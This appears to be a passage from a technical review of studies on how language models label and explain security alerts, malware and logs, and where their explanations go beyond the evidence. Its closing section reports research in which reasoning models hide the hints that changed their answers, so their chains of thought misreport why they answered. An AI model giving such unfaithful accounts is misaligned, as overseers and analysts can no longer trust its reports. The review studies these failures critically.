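| Wudali and colleagues | Splunk rules | 360 | GPT-4 Turbo (historical) | Exact technique or sub-technique | Precision 0.31–0.52, recall 0.46–0.75 |
| *Beyond Single Reports* | Written reports | 90, on three attacks | Llama 3.1 8B (historical) | Technique in the key for the whole attack | Median F1 0.60 |
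| Nguyen and colleagues | Short written reports | 6 | Llama 2 (historical) | Technique number or name | F1 0.12–0.27 |

No two of these rows are directly comparable, and the same model can score very differently from one test to another. The right technique was among gpt-oss-120b's five guesses for 67% of the Linux attacks, but its F1 for rule tags in CTI-REALM was 0.14. Gemma-4-31B scored 65% and 0.30 on the same two tests. These gaps probably reflect differences between the tasks more than the models' ability to recognise techniques. In the Linux test a model only had to label a prepared graph, while in CTI-REALM it had to complete a long task and add tags without being asked.

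Only studies that change the input while keeping the same model show how the input affects results. Replacing raw logs with a graph raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 16% to 67%, and adding web search results to rule descriptions raised GPT-4 Turbo's recall from 0.54 to 0.75. Both changes gave the model a clearer account of what had happened. These results support the expectation that named behaviour is easier to label than raw events, though neither study compares a log with a written report of the same attack.

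### Scores for tactics

Choosing among about a dozen tactics should be easier than choosing among hundreds of techniques. Daniel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which trained classifiers sorted network rules into 12 tactics with an F1 of about 0.9. For techniques, Wudali and colleagues list an early test in which ChatGPT achieved a recall of at most 0.68 on Snort rules.

The gap is much smaller between similar methods. Wudali and colleagues report that a BERT-based method from 2023 sorted Splunk rules into 14 tactics with a recall of 0.72, while their own BERT classifier reached 0.68 on the far larger set of techniques and sub-techniques. The two tests used different rules, so the four-point gap isn't a reliable estimate. All of these figures are historical, and the tactic scores come from classifiers that don't write explanations.

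None of the tests on current models described here includes a separate score for tactics. Software can look up the tactics for each technique a model gives, as Daniel and colleagues did. Every correct technique then gets the correct list of tactics, and some wrong techniques do too. Many of the wrong techniques in *Beyond Single Reports* shared a tactic with a correct one, so checking only the tactics could miss those errors.

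A lookup can't measure whether a model understood the attacker's goal in a particular case. The Linux study doesn't measure this either, because it required models to name a tactic with each label but scored only the technique and sub-technique.

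## Imagined behaviour in explanations of malware and code

A technique label names a general kind of action, but an explanation of a suspicious file usually also describes what the program itself does, such as which data it steals and how it receives commands. The model often has to infer this from the file alone, without a record of the program running. It may then describe what similar malware typically does, even if this file's code does something else.

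### What a file can prove

Suppose the analysts on the FIN-14 case recover `update23.exe` and give it to a model. They probably don't have the source code, the text the program's author wrote. A disassembler can translate the file into assembly, with one line for each machine instruction. A decompiler reconstructs something closer to source code, usually without the original names of functions and variables. The file also contains a list of imports (functions it uses from Windows or other libraries) and strings (pieces of text such as file names and web addresses).

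| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The import `InternetOpenUrl` | The program has access to a Windows function that opens web addresses | Whether any code calls the function, and with which address |
| A string with a web address | The address is in the file | Whether the program uses it |
| Assembly or decompiled code that reads saved passwords and puts them in a web request | The program would try to send the passwords if this code ran | Whether the code ever ran |
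| Source code | The same, and more legibly | Whether the code ever ran, and whether this file came from this source |
| A sandbox report or network log that contains the request | The program sent the request on that occasion | What it does on other machines |

Everything in the file is evidence of capability, meaning what the program could do. Evidence of observed behaviour has to come from a machine that ran the program. A missing import proves little, because malware can look up Windows functions while it runs instead of listing them.

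Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* contains an example of a capability being reported as a behaviour. Project Ire is a prototype agent that decompiles programs and decides whether they are malicious. In one malicious Windows driver, it found a function that sends web requests and reads the replies. Its report accurately noted that this "could be leveraged" for data theft or for command and control, the channel through which an attacker directs infected machines. But the report's conclusion describes the program as probably designed to communicate with remote servers, and Microsoft's summary lists web-based command and control among the features the system identified. This may well be true of the driver, but a function that can fetch any web page doesn't show it.

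### Behaviour inferred from names

Function names can easily lead models to describe false behaviour because their training data includes so much about how malware uses these functions. *LCC-LLM* (2026) prints a model's reasoning about a malicious Windows library that uses VirtualAlloc and CreateRemoteThread. VirtualAlloc reserves memory, and the model suggested that malware might use it to hold stolen data. CreateRemoteThread can start code inside another process, so the model suggested that the library injects code into legitimate programs, which it described as common among banking trojans.

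It is reasonable to suspect injection here. VirtualAlloc only reserves memory in the program's own process, so to confirm injection an analyst would look for the step that writes code into the other process. Neither function is specific to stealing data or to banks.

Phone apps raise the same problem with permissions. *Malaika* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious Android app in which one component reads incoming text messages and puts them in a queue. Android later starts another component, which sends them over the internet. A map of which functions call each other doesn't connect the two components, because the link runs through Android. A model that traces the code only as far as the queue misses the theft. It could still guess correctly from the app's permissions to read messages and use the internet, but it would make the same guess about a harmless backup app.

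Malaika is a system in which one AI agent proposes behaviours and another reviews the evidence. When Qian and colleagues replaced its code-analysis tools with ordinary file browsing, the number of technique labels outside the reference list rose from 37 to 121 across 20 apps. They found that the model relied more on permissions, suspicious strings and isolated functions.

Project Ire also suggested that a function in another program might detect debuggers, the tools analysts use to run code step by step, because the function triggered interrupts 0x3 and 0x29. Debuggers do use interrupt 0x3, but ordinary Windows programs use 0x29 to shut down after an internal error. The system's checking tool marked the suggestion as unsupported, and Microsoft later changed the decompiler's rules to fix the problem.

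### Missing code, memory and over-specific names

Packed malware keeps its real code compressed or encrypted until it runs. The packed file exposes little more than the unpacking routine, so a model cannot derive a full account of the program's behaviour from it.

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?*, tested a milder form of missing information. Seven models analysed Android apps from descriptions of their functions, with and without information about the functions that each one calls or is called by. One score measured whether the functions a model cited as evidence existed in its input. Without the extra information, this score fell from 90% to 75% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 69% to 53% for Llama 3.1 8B. It changed by about three points or less for the other five models, so missing context doesn't always lead to invention.

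Models can also supply missing details from memory. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on competition puzzles in which the player analyses a program to find a hidden text. For one public collection, models could give hidden texts from the puzzle descriptions alone. For another, they showed almost no such recall, and they still solved most of the puzzles they had solved before when the researchers renamed or reworded them. The puzzles aren't malware, but detailed analyses of famous malware families are just as easy to find online.

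Hasui, Matsugaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis*, tested whether a model was relying on recall when it described Mirai, malware that takes over routers, cameras and similar devices. Claude Opus 4.5 described all 20 tested elements of Mirai's communication correctly, but Mirai's source code has been public since 2016, so the model may have seen it in training. The researchers therefore built a variant with changed values, including random new numbers for its ten attack commands. Claude Opus 4.7 reported all the new numbers correctly.

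In one early run, the model gave the original server address instead of the new one. The researchers had accidentally left the old address in the file, so the model could have read it there rather than recalled it. The model also failed to find one of the changed constants until they gave it a tool for reading raw bytes. The experiment shows that a model can read values that contradict what it may remember. Memory may still have helped, because the variant kept Mirai's structure and the model could have used knowledge of the source to work out where to look.

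Benkraouda and colleagues score recognising an algorithm separately from naming it, so a model gets credit for spotting what the code does even if it never gives the standard name. Sometimes a model understands roughly what the code does but gives it too specific a name. For example, it might see code that turns text into a short number and call it CRC-32, a standard checksum, when it is a custom hash. This can waste an analyst's time, because malware often stores hashes of Windows function names in place of the names, and trying to match them using CRC-32 will find nothing.

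### What "90.9% accuracy" counted

Hasui and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model explained malware behaviour with up to 90.9% accuracy. The figure comes from *Feasibility Study for Supporting Static Malware Analysis Using LLM* (Fujii and Yamagishi, 2024), a study of a single sample of the Babuk ransomware. The researchers listed 11 things that the malware does, based on an article about it by the security company Cisco Talos. GPT-4 (May 2023 version) then explained each of the 62 functions in the program that didn't come from a standard library, and the researchers counted how many of the 11 behaviours appeared in its explanations.

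With decompiled code, GPT-4 covered 10 of the 11 behaviours under three of the five prompts and 9 under the other two. With assembly, it covered between 1 and 3. The 90.9% is therefore the best recall on one sample, and one more missed behaviour would have lowered it to 81.8%. False statements don't affect recall, so GPT-4 could have invented ten further behaviours without lowering its score.

Fujii and Yamagishi looked for invented behaviour and found none, but they call for a quantitative test on more data. One of the six analysts who used the explanations complained that they forcibly linked unrelated things to malware. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it instructed GPT-4 to act as a malware analyst and focus on the suspicious parts of each function, whether or not the function had any.

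### An audit of 2,148 claims

Measuring false statements requires checking everything an explanation asserts. Karbab (2026) did this in *AsmRAG* for a system that compares suspicious Windows programs with known malware. The system selects the function that best represents the match and retrieves a similar function from a known sample. The language model gpt-oss-20b then explains what the two functions have in common.

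Karbab took explanations for 500 malicious programs from 17 families and split them into 2,148 atomic claims, such as "uses ROR-13 hashing". Claude Opus 4.5 judged each claim separately, with the assembly of both functions as evidence. It had to cite specific instructions before choosing one of three labels:

- Supported: the claim is visible in the suspicious function and also holds for the comparison function.
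- Partially supported: the claim holds for the comparison function but is only weakly visible in the suspicious one.
- Unsupported: neither function bears the claim out.

Claude judged every claim three times, and the majority label counted.

| Type of claim | Claims | Supported | Partially supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical (registers, constants, loops) | 1,084 | 97.1% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
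| Structural (layout of the code, patterns of system calls) | 617 | 90.8% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| Behavioural (role in the attack, meaning of communications) | 447 | 81.6% | 11.1% | 7.3% |
| All claims, as published | 2,148 | 91.1% | 6.3% | 2.6% |

Behavioural claims make up about a fifth of all claims but about two thirds of the unsupported ones. In a typical error, the model named a particular command-and-control protocol that the assembly didn't show. The three rows average 2.3% unsupported, not 2.6%, a difference too large for rounding to explain but too small to change the overall finding.

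An average explanation contains 4.3 claims. If errors are independent, the chance that it has at least one unsupported claim is 1 − 0.974^4.3, or about 11%. The true share can't be much higher, because the unsupported claims (2.6% of the total, or about 56) can affect at most 56 of the 500 explanations. It would be lower if several errors fell in the same explanation.

The partially supported claims also matter, because the analyst wants to know about the suspicious program, not the comparison sample. If the comparison function decrypts text and the suspicious one contains only a hint of this, the claim "It decrypts text" counts as partially supported, although the model may have carried the behaviour over from the comparison function. Counting these claims as errors raises the rate to 8.9% overall and 18.4% for behavioural claims, and about a third of explanations contain at least one. The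 labels also don't clearly cover a claim that is true of the comparison function but has no basis in the suspicious one.

A reverse engineer with 11 years of experience independently labelled 200 of the claims to check Claude's judgements, and disagreed with Claude on 19. Of these disagreements, 16 involved the partially supported category. Karbab reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, but this doesn't fit the counts. If both used the three labels in the published proportions, they would agree on about 83% of claims by chance, and 19 disagreements would give a kappa of about 0.43. A typical sample of 200 claims would also contain only about five unsupported ones, so the check is a weak test of how well Claude recognises them.

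Karbab also ran an audit without the model judge, on another set of malware for which he had the source code. A program checked whether the algorithms and constants named in 120 explanations appeared in the source. Of 527 such claims, 11 (2.1%) referred to something that wasn't there, mostly over-specific names like CRC-32. Karbab takes the similarity between this rate and the main audit's 2.6% as confirmation of the main result. But this audit left out the behavioural claims that caused most of the errors in the main one, so the two rates measure different things. A search of the source file can also count an algorithm as present when it belongs to a different function, or miss a real one that the malware's author called something else.

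The conditions favoured the model. Karbab excluded packed files, every program in the main audit was malicious, and the model had a similar piece of known malware for comparison. Error rates on packed or harmless files could be much higher.

The way an explanation is split into claims also determines which errors an audit can find. In Karbab's worked example, the explanation links a function to the Ramnit malware family and describes how the function finds Windows functions by hashing their names with ROR-13. The list of verified claims covers the hashing method but not the link to Ramnit. Many unrelated malware families use the same method, so it can't establish the family on its own.

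### From evidence to verdict

Karbab's audit covers one function at a time, but an analyst usually needs an account of the whole program. Zheng and colleagues built the MalEval benchmark to find where such an account goes wrong. It contains 230 malicious Android apps, 25 harmless ones and 62 expert reports on the malware families.

The model first describes each function that the app can reach and rates how sensitive it is. Up to 300 of the highest-rated descriptions then go back into the model, which works in stages:

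1. Evidence: the model lists actions in a fixed form, such as "send, call logs, command-and-control server", and cites the functions that support each one.
2. Behaviour: it groups this evidence under 12 broad labels, such as privacy stealing or remote control.
3. Verdict: it decides whether the app is malicious and, if so, which category it belongs to.

Results for five of the seven models, all from 2024 or 2025, show how performance varies between stages:

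| Model | Evidence F1 | Behaviour F1 | Category F1 | Malicious apps recognised | Harmless apps cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.0% | 60.5% | 32.9% | 89.7% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.6% | 61.3% | 25.3% | 96.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2% | 67.0% | 28.9% | 98.3% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.1% | 55.0% | 7.6% | 96.6% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.9% | 36.4% | 11.6% | 78.2% | 40.9% |

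Models were much better at naming behaviours than at listing the evidence for them, partly because a dozen broad labels are easier to match than detailed actions. A model can therefore reach the right label from the wrong evidence. Invented evidence only partly explains the low evidence scores. The expert reports describe whole malware families, and some of what they describe may not be visible in a particular app's code, especially in the 41 packed samples.

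The evidence score also does not penalise invented targets. A match gets 0.6 points for the action, 0.3 for the thing acted on and 0.1 for the target, and it needs at least 0.8 to count. The action and the thing acted on must therefore both be right, but the target makes no difference. A model that correctly reports that an app steals passwords but invents where the app sends them gets full credit.

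GPT-4o-mini recognised nearly all the malware but cleared only nine of the 25 harmless apps. In one harmless app, a model mistook WorkManager, Android's standard scheduler for background tasks, for a command-and-control mechanism. When Zheng and colleagues added information such as the app's name and signing details, GPT-4o-mini cleared 17 harmless apps, but the F1 score for the evidence it gave fell from 19.1% to 15.4%.

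The models' own descriptions may also make harmless code look suspicious. DeepSeek-R1 cleared 96% of the harmless apps when it received decompiled code instead of its descriptions, up from 60%. But the code was so long that only 28% of the selected functions fitted, so the model may have cleared more apps because it saw less of their code. It also recognised 89.5% of the malware, down from 96%.

Zheng and colleagues then examined 350 reports by hand, covering 50 malicious apps and all seven models. The main failures were choosing the wrong category despite good evidence (36%), missing the decisive evidence (34%) and failing to connect the pieces of evidence (24%). Only 2.6% were unsupported extrapolations, which matches Karbab's figure by coincidence. This percentage probably understates how often the models invented behaviour, because the researchers classified each faulty report by the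 earliest stage at which it failed. A report that missed the key evidence and then invented a behaviour counted only as missing evidence.

In another 4% of the failures, the model found the evidence but misinterpreted it. One app claimed to increase a user's Instagram following, but it displayed a fake login page and sent the passwords to the attacker. The model identified a web page and advertising software, and classified the app as harmless.

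More recent agents still overinterpret real evidence. Qian and colleagues gave a sample of the GolfSpy spyware to Claude Code, a coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.7 with instructions for malware analysis. The agent returned 17 technique labels, nine of which weren't in the reference list for the family. The researchers checked these nine by hand and found that three described real behaviour missing from the list, one was a nonexistent identifier and one was debatable.

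The code did not support the other four. For example, the agent reported an encrypted communication channel when the app had only disguised some text with Base64 and XOR. It also reported that the app had gained administrator rights over the phone, when the app had only asked for permission to read messages and contacts. Malaika, running the older DeepSeek-V3.2, matched the same number of techniques in the reference list and gave only three labels outside it. Across all 20 apps, though, it found fewer than half as many of the listed techniques as Claude Code.

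The disguised text and the permission requests are in GolfSpy, so an analyst who looks up the cited code will find it. To catch the error, the analyst has to check whether that code is enough to support the claim.

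## Unsupported statements in explanations of network, host and web alerts

Logs record what happened, while program code shows only what a program could do. But each log line covers one small event, so the model still has to work out what the events add up to. It can get this wrong even when every address and file name in its explanation is correct.

### Four ways to go beyond the log

Some invented log lines for the FIN-14 case show how this happens. Suppose the company's firewall recorded this:

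```
09:14:07  FIN-14 -> 203.0.113.45:80  action=blocked
```

FIN-14 tried to connect to 203.0.113.45, and the firewall blocked the connection. A model that writes "FIN-14 downloaded the program from 203.0.113.45" reports an attempted connection as a successful one. "The firewall prevented the download" is also unsupported, because the script had a fallback address and may have downloaded the program from there.

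A model can also treat two events as cause and effect because they are close in time:

```
09:14:09  chrome.exe connects to 192.0.2.80
09:14:11  C:\Users\Public\update23.exe created
```

These lines suggest that the user downloaded the file in Chrome, but PowerShell created it. Sysmon's file-creation record, event 11, would show which process created the file. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a real case of this kind. Its agent, which searches logs to trace an alert to its origin, followed a network alert from `DownloadSDKServer.exe` back to several Edge browser processes. It found no further evidence there, so the causal chain remained unconfirmed.

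The next error comes from a search that failed:

```
query: logons from FIN-14 to other machines, 09:00-12:00
status=timeout  rows=0
```

The statement "The attacker did not reach other machines" is unsupported if it is based on zero results from a search that never finished. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), one model chooses the database queries and another summarises the results. The second model's instructions forbid invented data, but they would not prevent this error if a failed query reached the model as an empty list. *PocketAgents* (2026), a library of defensive agents, records an exhausted query budget as a separate outcome, so a reviewer can distinguish an unfinished investigation from one that found nothing.

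Even a completed search can miss activity that the logs never captured. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) describes a public test dataset that lacks some of the attacker's commands and the names of some key processes. Such logs can support the claim that no further activity was recorded, but not the claim that none occurred.

Finally, a model can fill a gap with the usual course of an attack:

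```
09:14:11  powershell.exe creates C:\Users\Public\update23.exe
11:40:52  FIN-14 sends 48 MB to 192.0.2.15
```

A model might write that the program ran, collected the user's documents and sent them to the attacker. Many intrusions follow that sequence, but these lines don't show that the program ran or which process sent the data, so the transfer could be a backup.

### Routine maintenance described as an attack

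In *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) found many such stories in the published reports of OCR-APT, an earlier system. OCR-APT uses a model to turn the suspicious parts of a computer's activity record into a report organised by attack stage, such as reconnaissance or persistence. On a FreeBSD server, the reports described `vmstat`, a standard program that displays memory and processor use, as internal reconnaissance. They described a routine backup of package information as fileless execution, privilege escalation and persistence.

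The programs did run, so these statements are unsupported interpretations of real events. The report format may have contributed, since a list of attack stages can lead the model to find something for each one. The reports also put only three of the server's 16 known indicators in the correct stage.

Zheng, He and colleagues built ANCHOR, a system that gives the model a description of what is normal on the machine and keeps a record of earlier high-confidence findings. When both systems used GPT-4o-mini, ANCHOR found 14 of the 16 indicators and OCR-APT found 11. ANCHOR put six of its 14 in the correct stage, compared with three for OCR-APT.

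Neither score falls when a report describes harmless activity as an attack, so the comparison doesn't show how much ANCHOR reduces that error. One of ANCHOR's rules could even cause the error. If the model labels activity suspicious and any file, process or address involved has no record of normal use, the software upgrades the label to "highly suspicious". A newly installed program might have no such record, and ANCHOR would then use the finding as evidence in later judgements.

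### Correct numbers with the wrong meaning

Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues (2025), in *eX-NIDS*, tested explanations of network flow records, which summarise a connection by its addresses, duration and amount of data. Two now outdated models explained 50 malicious flows that a detection system had flagged. In some runs, the models also received definitions of the fields, the reputation of the addresses and a history of earlier connections. Two experts checked each explanation.

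| Model and input | Field values used consistently | No invented or false facts | Every argument correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, flow record only | 84% | 42% | 26% |
| Llama 3 70B, with context | 100% | 90% | 36% |
| GPT-4, flow record only | 96% | 78% | 40% |
| GPT-4, with context | 100% | 92% | 80% |

When given only the flow record, GPT-4 nearly always used the values consistently, but most of its explanations contained at least one bad argument. A typical one was that high port numbers are suspicious, although ordinary programs use them all the time.

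Even the 80% may be too high. In one printed example, the record gives a duration of 4,294,920 milliseconds, and GPT-4, with the added context, described a connection of over 71 minutes that might serve to maintain unauthorised access. But the record also gives a duration of 47 milliseconds in each direction. Sending 1,247 bytes in 47 milliseconds fits the listed speed of 200,000 bits per second. Sending them over 71 minutes would give a speed of about 2 bits per second.

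The longer duration is almost certainly a software error. If a program stores −47 milliseconds as an unsigned 32-bit number of microseconds, the result is 4,294,920 milliseconds. Houssel and colleagues treat a nearly identical value as a real 71 minutes when they explain their scoring, so the experts may have accepted arguments based on such values as correct.

Models also misread individual packets, the small units in which networks send data. *PAIEL*, a paper by Kaneko, Okada and colleagues from a February 2026 workshop at the NDSS security conference, used Mixtral-8x7B, another older model. One packet carried a command for a device in a building control system to write to a file, with the value 12 in its "Record Data" field. Given only the packet, the model wrongly described the data as 12 bytes long. When software added the protocol's definition of the operation and related text, the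 model correctly described 12 as the content to be written.

GPT-4o then checked whether the packet or the retrieved text supported each statement in PAIEL's explanations. It found support for 87.6% of the statements for BACnet, a protocol for building equipment, and 69.5% for DNP3, which power companies use. The paper calls this measure faithfulness, but it doesn't test whether a stated reason determined a verdict. Some of the unsupported statements may also be correct general knowledge that the model added.

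There is no such score for the model without PAIEL. On a separate set of packets from real alerts, one of the researchers rated accuracy from 1 to 5 and gave the plain model 4.86 and PAIEL 4.84. These ratings don't show that the added text made explanations more accurate overall, though the error about 12 bytes is real. The added text did make explanations more relevant, raising the relevance rating from 3.18 to 3.82.

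### A request for card details that wasn't there

*Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis* (Cohen, 2025) describes a tool in which a small model inspects web pages inside the user's browser. The model receives the page's address and visible text, features of its code, and a record of what the page did when it loaded. It correctly flagged one phishing page but wrongly explained that the page asked for credit card details. The page targeted e-mail accounts. Cohen suspects that the model assumed there was a request for card details because the page contained words such as "secure account".

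A security expert rated a sample of the explanations. About 90% were correct and sufficient, 8% were partly correct or vague, and 2% were wrong or contained an invented detail. The expert judged correctness mainly by whether the explanation identified the right threat, so smaller errors could pass. In one of Cohen's examples of a successful analysis, the model lists "multiple hyphens" among the warning signs in a fake Microsoft login address, but the printed address contains only one. The verdict is still right, and few readers would notice the error.

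### The attack-investigation benchmark

The largest of these tests on host logs is AuditBench, which Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues published in June 2026 in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*. It contains 51 scenarios, 36 with attacks and 15 with only harmless activity. The researchers recorded 25 on their own Linux and Windows machines and took the other 26 from DARPA OpTC, a public collection of system logs.

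The models tested were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, all released in 2025. In the classification task, the model decided whether the logs showed an attack. In the other three tasks, it looked for persistence, movement to other machines (lateral movement) or data theft (exfiltration).

The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a one-paragraph description of each attack from their own notes and the ATT&CK entry. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored how well the description supported each explanation, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

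| Task | Average score | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 3.79 | 3.34 | 4.27 |
| Exfiltration | 4.23 | 3.67 | 5.00 |
| Persistence | 4.42 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Lateral movement | 4.64 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

These scores cover only activity that the model correctly flagged, so missed attacks don't lower a model's score. GPT-5 has a perfect 5.00 for lateral movement, but it found only two of the 24 instances in the processed logs. The average gives that score the same weight as the 4.80 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which found 12.

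The judge compared each explanation with the description of the attack, not with the logs. The models read long logs in separate chunks, so a chunk might show only part of an attack. If the model filled in the rest with a typical attack sequence and guessed correctly, the guess would match the description and could raise the score. Gemini 2.5 Flash also rated its own explanations, but it gave itself the lowest score for classification, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

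As a check, two of the researchers rated 30 explanations by hand. The weighted kappa between the two researchers was 0.409, and between the judge and their agreed ratings it was 0.575. In both comparisons, 28 of the 30 scores were within one point. The check supports the broad finding that most of these explanations matched the attack fairly well. But the four task averages are also within one point of each other, so the differences between tasks could easily be noise.

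The benchmark didn't score explanations of false alarms. In the classification task, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 134 of 166 harmless chunks of processed logs as attacks, while GPT-5 flagged 15. An analyst using Gemini would therefore mostly read explanations of a kind that the benchmark didn't score.

Anand and colleagues read the reasoning behind 19 false alarms that at least four models raised. In 18 of them, the models relied heavily on the names of files, processes or tasks. For example, GPT-5 mini took the file name `login_keys_64bit.bat` as a strong sign of password or keystroke theft, and two models treated a scheduled task called `clear_logs` as evidence that someone was destroying security records. Models draw the same kind of inference from function names in code.

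In 17 of the 19 cases, the models also relied on the order of events. When Windows Explorer started a script program that ran two scripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash described the chain as typical of password theft or hidden activity after a break-in. The same chain would appear if an employee double-clicked a harmless script. Four of the 19 cases were ambiguous even to the researchers, including one in which something had disabled system integrity checks. The dataset's creators labelled that activity harmless, but a SOC might well want to investigate it.

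### How well analysts explain their own decisions

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at one European SOC six real cases from their workplace. The analysts had 30 minutes to classify each case as a true or false alarm and write down why. They could use their normal tools, but not AI.

They classified 60 of the 72 cases correctly (83%), but also gave a technically accurate justification in only 22 of the 72 (31%). The published results for individual cases add up to 23, or 32%. The paper's abstract gives 39% because it excludes cases with a wrong decision or no explanation.

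The gap was widest for a false alarm caused by software developers' ordinary traffic. Eleven analysts classified it correctly, but only one explained it. Another case was a blocked connection to an attacker's server, much like the firewall line from FIN-14. It was still a true alarm, because something on the machine had tried to connect. Nine analysts recognised this, and five of them gave a valid reason. Some of the others just repeated the alert's name.

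These results don't show that models explain alerts better than people, because no model received these six cases and the scoring differs from that in the model studies. GPT-4's 40% in the flow test looks similar to the analysts' 31%, but an explanation in that test failed if it contained a single bad argument, while an analyst's answer could fail because it was vague. The analysts were also short of time, and many may have known more than they wrote.

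The results show that a correct verdict is weak evidence of a correct explanation, even when a person writes both. They also suggest caution in grading a model against analysts' notes. An analyst who can't explain an alert may have trouble noticing that a model has explained it wrongly, although the study didn't test this.

### Alerts rewritten for ordinary users

Home users have no SOC to ask, so some tools use a model to turn technical alerts into plain advice. *Does Johnny Get the Message?* (Jüttner and Buchmann, 2025) proposes that a rater score these messages from 0 to 4 on each of seven qualities: consequences, context, countermeasures, correctness, intuitiveness, personalisation and urgency.

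The paper's main example is a one-line alert about a web server's reply that had arrived in pieces in an abnormal way. GPT-4o told the homeowner that this didn't confirm an attack but was "a strong indication" that a device might be compromised or targeted, called the matter serious and advised immediate action. A badly programmed web server could also trigger the alert, so it doesn't justify such a strong warning. Questions in the prompt about which devices could be under attack and what would happen if the user did nothing probably encouraged the exaggeration.

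Jüttner and Buchmann still gave the message 4 out of 4 for correctness, because it mentioned that the irregularity was not an attack in itself. It also got 4 for urgency. Their scale can also reward unsupported detail because the top score for consequences requires the message to name affected devices, even though an alert may not identify any. A model could gain points by guessing a device the user owns, and a rater who has only the alert might not recognise the guess.

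The assessment did find some bad advice. DeepSeek R1 recommended `C@meraSunset2024` as a new camera password, which an attacker could guess with a list of common words. Grok 3 once suggested a similar password but otherwise got top marks.

At least this scale scores correctness separately from how easily a layperson can understand the message. A readability rating alone can't detect fabrication, because a false statement can be as clear as a true one. Accurate explanations may score lower on readability if they include necessary technical detail. The SOC analysts who compared PAIEL with the plain model rated the plain model's explanations more readable (3.71 against 3.29) but less accurate (3.50 against 3.83). Only seven analysts took part, and the accuracy averages fit six answers, which would put the two accuracy totals two points apart. The difference is therefore weak evidence, but the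 ratings do show that a higher readability score doesn't always come with a higher accuracy score.

Comprehension tests also don't measure whether an explanation is correct. Houssel and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people who read a model's explanations of a detection system scored 39.5% higher on a quiz than people who read rule-based ones, and rated the model's text as more readable. The study didn't rigorously check whether that text was correct. A reader can easily understand and remember a false statement that a connection lasted 71 minutes, but needs the flow record to discover the error.

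## Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

No log records why a model reached its verdict, so researchers test faithfulness by changing the model's input or written reasoning and seeing whether the verdict changes.

### One phishing email

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal, 2025) discusses an email that claims to come from Chase Bank and asks the recipient to complete an urgent security survey. Wizard 7B, a small open-weight model, classified it as phishing. Its stated reasons were that the sender's address doesn't match Chase's domain and that the email pressures the reader to respond quickly.

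This explanation is plausible, meaning that a reader would find it convincing. It is also correct, because both cues are in the email and both suggest phishing. But it may not be faithful. Suppose the SOC substitutes a genuine Chase address and removes the urgent wording, and the verdict is still "phishing". It then deletes the word "bank" and gets "legitimate". In that case, the verdict depended on a word that the explanation never mentioned. The model might also flag the bank's real emails, and the analyst couldn't tell this from the explanation.

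A faithful explanation can also reveal a bad reason. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026), models classified network traffic using the outputs of several detection tools, some of which the researchers had corrupted. When models followed the corrupted outputs, 95% of their explanations cited the number of tools that agreed. According to the paper, that number did determine the verdicts, so these explanations seem faithful. But counting how many tools agree is a poor method when an attacker can influence them.

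The researchers then added a check that compared each connection with known traffic. In 307 cases, the model adopted the corrupted label even though the check supported the correct one, and 88% of the explanations cited the check as support for the wrong label. These explanations are incorrect, but a reader can't tell from the text whether the model misread the check before deciding or misdescribed it afterwards.

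*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that didn't. The stated reason for FIN-14 was both, because it omitted the severity field and cited Word's role, which didn't affect the verdict. Karbab and the PAIEL paper use "faithfulness" differently, to mean that the evidence supports a claim.

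### What reasoning models disclose

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes two experiments from 2023 that shaped later work. Turpin and colleagues added a hint, such as a suggested answer, to a question. They counted the model's explanation as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer but the explanation didn't mention the hint. Lanham and colleagues altered the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before answering. They cut it short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with dots, and checked whether the answer changed.

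According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), such experiments test whether information passes from the prompt to the answer through the written reasoning or bypasses it. If the answer stays the same after the chain of thought is corrupted, that suggests the information bypassed the reasoning. However, Parcalabescu and Frank point out that the written reasoning barely improved accuracy in Lanham's experiments, so the models may not have needed it.

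Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, often fail to acknowledge hints that changed their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of the six hints, which all favoured the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer.

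Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. For comparison, Young used a keyword search and had three other models judge the cases it didn't settle.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
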